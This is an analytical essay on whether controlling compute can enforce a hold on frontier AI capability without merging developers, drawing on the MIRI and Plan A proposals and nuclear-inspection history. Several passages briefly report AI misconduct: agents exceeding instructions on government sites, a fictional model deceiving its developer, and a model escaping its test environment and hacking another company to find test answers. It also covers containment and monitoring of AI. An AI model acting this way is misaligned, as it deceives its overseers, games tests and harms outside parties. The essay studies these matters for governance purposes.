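# Compute Governance as a Substitute for Consolidating Frontier AI Developers

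## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Compute governance means steering AI development by controlling who has computing power, how much they have, and what they use it for. Under some plans for a safe transition to very advanced AI, the frontier developers, meaning the companies or projects able to train the most capable models of their time, would stop raising capability for a while. They would stop at a level where AI can already help with alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as people intend) but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, and they would use the time for that research. Enforcing this pause could involve consolidating frontier development under a single decision-maker, or leaving the developers independent and controlling the computing power they all need. The question is whether controlling computing power makes consolidation unnecessary.

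A developer can stop by itself, as OpenAI did in September 2026, when it halted training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume only with more safeguards in place and expected to have to pause again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that two months later OpenAI wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and asked for shared limits so that cautious developers would not fall behind. An earlier pause, over the summer, was narrower. It lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical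 capabilities* (2026) attributes the "great cost and delays" of that period to new security standards for its research systems.

These are the company's own accounts, and a firm that wants rules for its rivals has a reason to stress the disadvantages of acting without them. But the mechanism is clear. While one developer waits, the others keep training, and somebody less cautious develops the dangerous capability anyway.

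How strong the remedy must be depends on what the developers want. If all of them would gladly stop provided the others did, the problem is a lack of trust, and good evidence that everyone has stopped may be enough. If each would rather pull ahead while the rest wait, the evidence has to come with a penalty or a physical barrier. Nobody can know in advance which case applies, so a careful design has to assume the worse one. The same logic applies between countries, and the blogger josefely (2026) concludes from it in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a slowdown by one side alone does not work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is less pessimistic. It argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal, so China would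 slow somewhat too. That is an argument for starting alone, though the group still wants an international arrangement as early as possible.

### What a capability hold is

A capability hold is a period in which no developer may build AI above an agreed level of capability. People can keep using existing models, developers that are behind may catch up to the agreed level, and research that does not push past it continues. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes roughly this kind of hold. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop dangerous advances in capability while preserving access to current applications. The treaty relies on training limits and checks on chip use, so it can do this without merging the developers.

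Unlike a permanent ban, a hold comes with a condition for lifting it, such as convincing evidence that researchers can align the next generation of models. In practice, the longer a hold lasts, the more it resembles a ban. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan, would prohibit superintelligence for two decades, and whoever enforced that would have to build institutions much like those a permanent ban would need.

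In a slowdown, the ceiling keeps rising, but more slowly. Anthropic's chief executive asked for this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), where he wrote that developers should improve their models more slowly and that progress "will still seem fast". The fashionable term "pacing" covers both holds and slowdowns, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has complained that it is too vague to guide policy. The proposals from AI Futures Project illustrate the difference. If a company must use all its computing power to serve outside customers, it cannot do any frontier training, which makes the policy a hold. The policy is a slowdown if the company must use 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, because it can use the remaining 5 percent to raise capability.

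A delay in release is weaker still, because the developer can use the model internally, including to build its successor, while the public waits. Some of the danger comes from this internal use. OpenAI said in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability. A hold therefore has to cover even models that are never released.

All of this assumes that some level of AI capability is useful enough for alignment research but still short of catastrophic, and that somebody can recognize it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the tools that a halt would need by how ready they are. It puts defining measurable capability thresholds in the middle grade, meaning that this still needs significant effort before real-world use. Consolidation would not remove that difficulty, since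 a single project would also have to know where to stop.

### The two routes

Consolidation means bringing frontier development under one decision-maker, by merger, nationalization or a joint project. It is attractive for a hold because a single project has no domestic rival to race against. Its general drawback is the loss of competition, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* credits with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Compute governance would keep the competing developers but limit what they can do with their chips.

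### Compute and how developers spend it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models. It comes from specialized chips, housed by the thousand in data centers. One arithmetic operation on a chip is a FLOP, and analysts measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Because developers own many kinds of chips, analysts convert their fleets into equivalents of one Nvidia chip, the H100. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a month for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

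Training is the process that produces a model. It starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, followed by post-training, which teaches it to reason, follow instructions and carry out tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most language models received a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training until about September 2024. Researchers then found ways to use far more compute in post-training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 partly because additional post-training gave better returns.

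Experiments are trial runs in which researchers test new algorithms and data before committing to a large run. They also use a good deal of compute. Epoch AI cites a shortage of compute for experiments as one reason OpenAI could not easily have applied heavy post-training to a model with as much pre-training as GPT-4.5.

Inference is running a trained model. Most users know only external inference, such as a chatbot's reply to a customer. Developers also run models internally, for example as coding agents for their own staff or to generate the practice attempts from which a model learns in reinforcement learning. Generating those attempts is inference, but it is done to train a model, which makes it awkward to restrict either training or inference while permitting the other.

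*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that companies publish how they use their chips, gives an example of how an imaginary company might divide its compute. The company spends 64 percent on capabilities research, which includes experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and another 2 percent serves customers while also feeding back into training. About 7 percent is idle. These figures illustrate a reporting format and don't come from a real company. If they are roughly right, however, a rule about the size of single training runs would cover only some of the compute that makes models more capable.

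*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave four reasons to regulate AI through compute, even though algorithms, data and talent matter too. Later proposals build on this argument. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Computing power is also simple to measure. Finally, a small number of firms dominate key steps in the supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the production of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

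### Three instruments

Controls on chips determine who can obtain them and track where they go. They include export rules, shipment registers and, in the most restrictive case, the worldwide moratorium on new AI chips that Barnett and colleagues outline. These controls work early, and they can keep an actor with no chips out of frontier development altogether. Parts of them are ready. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, though they give their lowest grade to chips that securely report their own location. But the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, so location records don't show what developers who already own large fleets are doing with their chips.

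A training-run license is the official permission a developer needs to start a training run above a set size or capability. Licensing sets the limit that inspectors need to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones. It restrains only developers who apply, unless someone can find unlicensed runs and punish the developers responsible.

Compute monitoring means checking what declared chips are being used for. It takes place in declared data centers, which their owners have reported to the authority and opened to its checks. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with digital records, physical access and the right to question staff could make an unapproved run about as hard to hide as a takeoff from an air-traffic controller. The comparison is fair for declared data centers, but these inspections would not cover a covert project, one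 that develops AI on chips hidden from the authority. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats this as the general weakness of limits on AI research, because a developer can try to break any such limit on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Even inside a declared data center, inspectors have difficulty separating safety research from capability research. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and would rather make companies publish their safety work than ask a regulator to separate them.

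So the instruments depend on one another. Licensing sets the limit, monitoring detects breaches on known chips, and chip controls keep the number of unknown chips low. None of them stops a forbidden run already under way, so the authority also needs the power to switch chips off or otherwise halt the work, and it needs to act quickly.

### The substitution claim

The substitution claim is that compute governance can enforce a hold across independent developers, so that consolidation is unnecessary. It rests on six premises:

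1. Limiting compute limits capability.
2. The relevant chips can be found and kept track of.
3. An authority can set a limit, license training runs under it and revise it as circumstances change.
4. The authority can check how developers use declared chips.
5. The authority can stop a breach in time, before the developer has a model above the ceiling.
6. All this costs less in intrusion and legitimacy than consolidation would.

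Premises 1 to 5 concern whether the hold would work, and a serious failure in any of them could break it. If each had an independent 90 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59 percent. But they are not independent, since poor tracking of chips also undermines the checks on their use. They can also be partly true. Premise 1, for instance, depends on how fast algorithms improve. Capability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so a fixed limit in FLOP allows more capability as that efficiency rises.

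A comparison of five plans for halting or restricting dangerous AI, by Barnett and colleagues, gives some early evidence of how demanding the list is. Every plan needed substantial control over compute, and most relied on tools that do not yet have working prototypes. Barnett and colleagues also think governments may have to prohibit some algorithmic research, a measure outside compute governance.

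Still, an imperfect hold does not refute the claim, because premise 6 compares compute governance with consolidation. Consolidation can fail too, for example if a developer outside the merged project carries on.

### Three yardsticks

*Enforcement strength* is the likelihood that no developer gets above the ceiling while the hold lasts. It depends on the chance of detecting a breach and on how long it takes to halt the developer after detection, compared with how long the developer needs to finish. Covert projects count as much as licensed developers, so an arrangement that controls every declared chip but misses one large hidden cluster has low enforcement strength.

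*Intrusiveness* is how much developers, chip owners and researchers must reveal, submit to or give up. A mild measure is having manufacturers report their shipments. More intrusive measures in the catalogue by Barnett and colleagues include resident auditors, monitoring of consumer hardware, and records of where key researchers are and whom they work for. They concede that such measures would greatly expand governmental authority over AI, but argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would take far more invasive ones. Consolidation is intrusive in a different way, because owners lose control of their companies and researchers may lose the choice of employer.

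An arrangement has *legitimacy* if the people it binds, and the public in whose name it acts, have good reason to accept its authority. This depends on who decides, under what law, and who can overrule or remove them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) challenged Amodei's proposal on this point, asking whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself when the man calling for restraint runs the company that is winning the race. In an October 2026 Associated Press-NORC poll cited by josefely, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. That shows broad support for a slower pace, but it leaves open whether a company, a national regulator or an international body should set it.

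## What merging or nationalizing the developers would do for a hold

Compute governance can replace consolidation only if it would contribute as much to a hold. Combining the developers into a single project would make it much easier to stop frontier AI development domestically. But it would not bind anyone outside the project, and its effect on a hold would depend heavily on who ran the project and why they had set it up.

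### Three forms of consolidation

In a commercial merger, developers combine by purchase or agreement, and the resulting company answers to its shareholders. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the market is already fairly concentrated among both the companies that supply computing infrastructure and those that build models. Rising costs may reduce the number of frontier developers further, though not necessarily to one. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson explain why in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks, earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both still cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. A merged company could wait without losing customers to a domestic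 rival, but it would have no obligation to do so.

In a government takeover, the state decides what the developers may do, either as their owner or by giving them orders. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a newsletter from June 2026, mentioned reports that senior US officials had discussed acquiring stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated ceding some of OpenAI's shares. But small stakes in several competitors would not give the state this control, because each company would keep its own management. Orders might achieve more. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry in the interest of national defense, to reserve the necessary compute for one government project. Other companies would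 continue to exist but could not train frontier models. She notes that people disagree about whether this is feasible. If it is, the government would be using a very blunt form of compute governance to stop the project's rivals by taking away their chips.

In a joint project, companies or governments pool their staff and chips in a new organization. A national version would resemble the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the atomic bomb. An international version might resemble CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run together. Only an international project could bring American and Chinese developers under one decision-maker, but it is also the hardest to agree on. The best-known official proposal for a national project came in 2024, when a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a program like the Manhattan Project to win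 the race to AGI, not to stop it.

### The enforcement case and its critics

If eight independent developers are each 95 percent likely to keep to a hold, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them breaks it. Merging them into a single project removes that problem, but the hold then depends on one decision. Hadshar and Davidson argue that if a government merges its developers to beat China, it may find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even if its lead has grown. Hastings-Woodhouse also expects an American project to aim at beating China, so she would build the means of stopping into it from the start. The project would define levels of risk at which work must halt, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. It would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage, and Congress would give an expert board the power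 to refuse new training runs.

With a single project, developers would also have no domestic rival to fear. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but think the gain might be small, since teams inside the project could still race one another and regulation could reduce racing between separate companies. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies scrutinize their competitors' systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

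The point about teams is fairly weak for a hold, because an ambitious team has to ask for chips from the same management that ordered the stop, whereas an independent company has its own chips. The good effects of competition don't help much either, because a company can publish excellent safety research and still train a model above the ceiling. The point about regulation is the serious one, because if rules can restrain separate companies, there is much less reason to merge them.

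Merging the developers would also affect the security of model weights, the parameters a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model's capabilities without needing the compute that produced them, so during a hold a thief could start from the agreed ceiling and keep going. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money for each, and probably the help of government specialists. But it would also be a more tempting target, and Hadshar and Davidson expect more serious and perhaps earlier attacks on it. A very large project might be more exposed than several small ones, because every additional employee and building gives an attacker another way in. Hadshar and Davidson add that the government could provide strong security to several companies, or require it of them. They guess that a merger would do more to keep weights from minor thieves than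 from China, which has great resources and would try harder.

A merged project would inherit some of the developers' weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of what such a project would need, says that frontier developers' security is far below what is necessary against hostile states and that insiders are a major concern. It also warns that a project using the existing supply chain, which runs largely through Taiwan, could install compromised components in its own data centers. Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project even though it was centralized and secret. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

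A single management could also see where research was heading. This is probably its greatest advantage over an inspector who counts chips, because a better training method can begin as an idea and a few small experiments. Management would assign the researchers, read their results and cancel work that threatened to push a model over the ceiling. It would still depend on what its staff reported, since technical teams, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, will be the first to know about a dangerous capability. She recommends that they report at regular intervals, each time effective compute has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of capabilities. For emergencies she recommends something like CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours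 to under an hour.

Hadshar and Davidson object that a merger leaves fewer outsiders with the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. This matters most if the leaders themselves want to exceed the ceiling, because managers who can see all the research can also hide it.

Finally, merging the developers would pool their compute. The merged project could train faster than any of its parts and so pull further ahead of foreign developers. A larger lead would allow a longer hold, since a project that is a year ahead can stop for most of a year before a developer that keeps going catches up. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that, with government backing, the gas-fired power plants newly planned for 2027 could supply a single cluster drawing 7.4 gigawatts.

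Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the lead would grow. China might respond by merging its own developers, and might do it faster. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. Even if the lead did grow, the project would have to speed up to gain it, so it would reach the ceiling sooner and have less time to prepare for what came next.

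Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but they tentatively guess that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They would change their minds if, for instance, only one project could be made secure enough, or if regulation was very unlikely to restrain separate companies. They also put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, and someone who thinks the risk is much higher would care more about enforcement.

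Their verdict supports the substitution claim less than it appears to, because it relies on the view that governments can regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. They suggest, for example, that a central body should have to approve the training of significantly more capable AI, which amounts to a training-run license. Their conclusion therefore assumes a version of the substitution claim and can't be used to prove it.

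### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, depicts such a merger in detail. In one of its two endings, the committee that oversees OpenBrain, a fictional American company, votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain then discovers that its best model has been deceiving it, and goes back to weaker models whose reasoning people can read. Meanwhile, its Chinese rival, DeepCent, closes the gap.

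In the story, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, about five times DeepCent's share. This goes smoothly because the heads of the other companies accept token payments and positions in the merged project, and do not sue. Such cooperative company heads might have accepted a license limit too, so the story is little evidence of which route would work if they resisted.

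The merger doesn't produce a hold either. OpenBrain uses its larger share of compute to build safer models, but also more capable ones. By February 2028 its AI multiplies the speed of research by 200, against 150 for DeepCent's. In April it builds a superintelligence, although some of the people involved beg for more time. The merger has given them five months. It has also frightened China, which wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if they don't. The two governments discuss a joint international project and an international inspection body, but at first create neither. The treaty they sign in the summer eventually restrains the outsider through control over compute. It relies on replacing both countries' chips with new ones that can run only AI that complies with the treaty.

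This is a story, so it can't show how a real merger would go. Its creators don't recommend it either. Rodriguez and Cox describe both endings as disasters, one through extinction and the other through an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026 the group published a plan it would prefer, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries.

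### What a single project leaves undone

In *AI 2027*, a national merger also misses half of the world's compute. The United States has 70 percent of the total, but the project can absorb only 50 percent. The other 20 percent is in small clusters, runs critical applications or is too hard to secure. That is about twice what DeepCent has, though too scattered to be of much use for one large training run. The remaining 30 percent is abroad.

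A merger provides no new way to prevent all these chips from training a model above the ceiling, so the government would still need to track chips, restrict exports and check large clusters. For this reason, Hastings-Woodhouse adds a verification project to her design, which would develop ways of checking whether other countries keep to an agreement, including controls built into the chips. Consolidation can therefore replace compute governance only for the companies that join, and both routes need much the same controls for everyone else.

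To substitute for consolidation, compute governance has to restrain a handful of large domestic developers about as well as a common management would. The hard parts are stopping them quickly and knowing what research they are doing. Compute governance doesn't have to do better than consolidation against a foreign government or a covert project, since consolidation has no special way to restrain either.

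One disadvantage of a merged project is that nobody outside checks it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the expert board, internal auditors, and a team that monitors risk separately from the people who manage it. These would help, but most of them would work for the project or for the government that owns it. In *AI 2027*, the committee in charge consists of technology executives and government officials, including the president. Committee members can read the records of one another's conversations with the AI. They designed this to stop members from plotting against each other, but it would not stop them from going past a ceiling if they all agreed to do so.

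### The dispute over nuclear energy

People argued about inspection and single ownership long before AI. In January 1946 the US government asked a committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, how the world might control nuclear energy. The committee appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, with David Lilienthal as chairman. They answered in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

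The consultants began by looking for a workable inspection system. After seven weeks they agreed unanimously that countries could not rely on inspection if each kept running its own nuclear program. Peaceful and military work shared most of the same steps. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so an inspector would have had to judge what its operators intended.

Inspectors would also fall behind the technology. They would need to know as much as the evaders to catch a clever evasion, and nobody can look for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of. The consultants doubted that such experts would want a job of auditing and searching for bad faith. A single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked.

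But the main difficulty was rivalry between nations. A government that suspected its neighbor of cheating had a strong reason to start its own secret program, and each inspection would be a public challenge to the good faith of the country inspected.

The consultants proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own everything dangerous: the uranium and thorium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. This would make violations much easier to recognize. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a country that opened its own mine would be breaking the rules whatever it planned to do with the ore, and other countries would not have to wait for evidence of a bomb. The Authority would also attract better people than a police force, and its own research would keep it up to date.

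Countries and companies could do the safer work under license, with light inspection. For example, they could run small research reactors, or power reactors whose fuel the Authority had denatured by mixing in substances that made it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought about half of all nuclear power might be open to competition in this way. If a government seized the fuel of one such reactor, it might need two or three years to turn it into a few bombs, and other countries could react in the meantime.

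This is the strongest historical argument for putting dangerous technology under one owner, but it does not support a purely national AI project. Barnard and colleagues wrote that as long as the plants were all in the United States, other countries would have to trust American intentions or develop secret programs of their own. They wanted to distribute the Authority's plants among countries so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no advantage over the others.

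Nobody tried the plan. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations in June 1946, changed it substantially. Summerscales (2026) explains in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that Baruch added sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would begin to destroy its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union, which was secretly building a bomb, saw this as an attempt to preserve American dominance and proposed that disarmament come first. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

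Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that the failure had many causes, none of them decisive alone. The two powers already distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and the American government had given up hope by mid-1946. They also warn against drawing much from a single case. The two powers never agreed on a single owner, so we don't know how well one would have worked. The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), suggests with some hesitation that a monopoly over a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

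### How inspection turned out

The world got partial enforcement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear programs but doesn't own them. By then geologists had found that uranium was more abundant than the consultants had believed, so Summerscales thinks owning all the mines was no longer workable anyway. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as reported by Hatz, this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the superpowers could by then destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

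Iraq showed the limits of the inspections. It had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the sites it declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret program to enrich uranium, some of it in undeclared buildings at a complex they had been visiting for years.

The inspectors did better in North Korea, but their findings made little difference. Their samples showed in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. North Korea refused to let them into two suspected waste sites, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

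In response to the nuclear programs in Iraq and North Korea, the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997. It entitles inspectors to get more information, take environmental samples and visit undeclared sites, but only in countries that accept it. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. Inspection is part of the reason, along with alliances and the fact that many governments never wanted the bomb.

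A hold that relied on compute governance could fail in the same two ways. A covert project could go unnoticed, as Iraq's did. A developer could also be caught and carry on, as North Korea did, because nobody was able or willing to stop it. Consolidation within one country would not prevent either failure if the offender was abroad.

### Chips compared with uranium

Chips, like uranium, are a physical input that knowledge alone can't replace. In some ways they are easier to control, because only a few companies can make advanced chips, whereas prospectors can find new uranium deposits, as many did after 1946.

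Regulators can also use the consultants' best idea without owning anything. If every large cluster must be declared, an undeclared one is a violation whatever its owner is doing with it. The rule works less well inside a declared data center, where inspectors must again judge what the operators are doing, which the consultants wanted to avoid.

Other differences make chips harder to control. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an authority could have taken it over without disrupting much. AI is already used throughout the economy, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. An international owner would have to take the chips or models from these companies or work with them. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a legal study, describes organizations like the UN as often ill-suited to the direct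 participation of private firms. Countries may also be tempted to cheat for longer. Once a country can reliably strike back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which additional AI capability stops being worth having.

Inspectors would also have much less time to react to misuse of chips than of reactor fuel. The consultants could allow national power reactors because turning their fuel into bombs would take years. Chips that are serving customers today can start on a training run as soon as their owner reassigns them, and a large fleet can finish one in about a month. The closest equivalent to denatured fuel would be chips that can run only approved work, like those in the *AI 2027* treaty. Until such chips exist, inspectors who find a forbidden run in a large data center will have only weeks to stop it.

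## Two designs for a hold that keeps developers independent

The two most detailed proposals for restraining AI developers without merging them come from groups that think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published a draft international agreement in November 2025, and AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Both proposals begin with a deal between the United States and China and put nearly all advanced chips under inspection. MIRI would use this control to stop development for as long as necessary, possibly decades. AI Futures Project would let capability rise slowly and then hold it at about the level of the best human experts.

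### The MIRI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets developers start training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without approval, requires approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, sets a lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for post-training, which developers could otherwise use to keep improving existing models.

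To get approval, a developer reports its code, its data and the expected FLOP to a technical body set up under the agreement. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both agree, so each country can veto the other's runs. The technical body can examine the model at agreed points during training and pause the run if it finds something alarming. Developers may use only approved training methods, and inspectors treat any new algorithm they find as evidence of forbidden research.

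Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP but about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore secretly carry out a run that needs approval, but could hardly reach the prohibited size. Linking many small clusters could get around this limit, which is one reason the agreement also restricts research on distributed training.

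The limits on research go much further, covering more efficient AI chips, ways of making them, and any training method that would greatly raise general capability or reduce the compute it requires. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars remain legal. The drafters call the restrictions regrettable but see no alternative, because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling to about a third each year. If that continued, the limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a fifth of one H100 within four years to give the same protection. Most consumer PCs have between a tenth and a third of an H100's capacity, so inspectors would soon have to monitor people's home computers.

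An Executive Council governs all this by unanimous decision. Its first members are the United States and China, and other powerful countries may join later. The technical body can revise the FLOP thresholds unless a Council member vetoes the change, and in an emergency its director can change them unilaterally for up to 30 days. If a country tries to build superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities. A member must give 12 months' notice before leaving, during which the others may make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

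### Why the agreement is a halt

A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is far below what frontier developers use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the limit to train. By 2025, about 30 models had used more than ten times the limit, beginning with GPT-4. Companies could keep running and selling the models they had when the agreement took effect, and researchers could use those models to study alignment, but nobody could train a successor. The capability available for alignment research would therefore depend on when negotiations ended, whether or not that level was useful.

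If negotiators set a higher limit, the same machinery would enforce a hold of the kind defined earlier. The drafters argue against this because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces something dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also doubt that AI can do enough of the alignment research. Early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be riskier to build. The early systems might also be untrustworthy, and people would need good grounds for relying on their work. These are serious objections to holding AI at a useful level, but they apply equally to a merged project that tries to do so.

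The permission to keep running existing models has become harder to defend since 2025. The drafters wrote that controls on training are no longer enough once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, or can do much of the work of AI research. Inference then needs controls too, and these would be more invasive. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to its test. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it happened during inference, and a limit on new training would not stop an existing model from doing it again.

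MIRI's proposal would leave the companies independent but remove most of their reason to do research. MIRI concedes that this would be costly for the industry and for financial markets. It would lift the restrictions only under demanding conditions, which might include years of success in solving alignment problems, broad expert agreement that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse. Another possible condition is a cautious, globally monitored development project, so a halt enforced through compute could end in something fairly close to consolidation.

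The drafters also admit that keeping the chips is risky, because a country that openly broke the agreement could start a large training run at once. If the world had dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, this might take a decade or more. The drafters accept the risk so that people can keep using today's AI, and they rely on inspections and the will to enforce them.

### Plan A's slow climb and long pause

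AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a story in which the American government makes good decisions while other governments pursue their own interests. The group recommends the plan but gives something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

In the story, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, about a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. They stop large-scale AI research for about six months, then let it resume under a ceiling on capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains that both countries raise this ceiling together and by the same amount. Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models below it.

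Plan A slows AI development for several years and then holds capabilities steady. The hold begins in the mid-2030s, when the capability ceiling stops rising. By then AI can do what the best human experts do, but faster and more cheaply, and the two countries use enormous numbers of these systems for alignment research. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, but the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved by then.

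This matches the idea of a hold at a useful level much better than MIRI's agreement does, but the level is very high. In the story, only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs by 2036. The AI is safe at this stage mainly because it can't get out of heavily guarded data centers, where systems from other companies and countries monitor it. Astral Codex Ten concedes that such measures would not contain a superintelligence. If they also failed against expert-level AI, the countries would be holding at an already catastrophic level, and even perfect enforcement of the ceiling would not help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, told 80,000 Hours that he still sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe if the world adopts Plan A.

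### Which data centers may do what

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They then locate existing chips and move them into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. According to 80,000 Hours, the group estimates that about 99 percent of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centers that their owners could declare. Astral Codex Ten gives a related estimate that the governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group assumes that each side hides the other 1.5 percent and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can, and calculates that such a covert project would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

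Verification would be cheap, according to its proposers. They estimate that the first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that checking each new data center would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to its price, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center. These estimates leave out what companies would lose by revealing their research, and the technology would not be ready for another year or two.

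Plan A divides data centers by their work. Inference centers may only run approved models for customers, such as a model that answers a lawyer's question. Research centers, which auditors watch most closely, handle training, experiments, and any AI that helps with AI research, such as a model that helps design its successor. The governments can therefore restrict the inference that feeds into training without cutting off customers.

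Companies would still own and operate their research centers, but on shared campuses. The *ai 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes how American and Chinese auditors would make sure every company on a campus logs its activities. The United States and China would agree on the rules, each country would apply them to its own developers, and the others could check that it did. No international regulator would give the companies orders.

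### Published research

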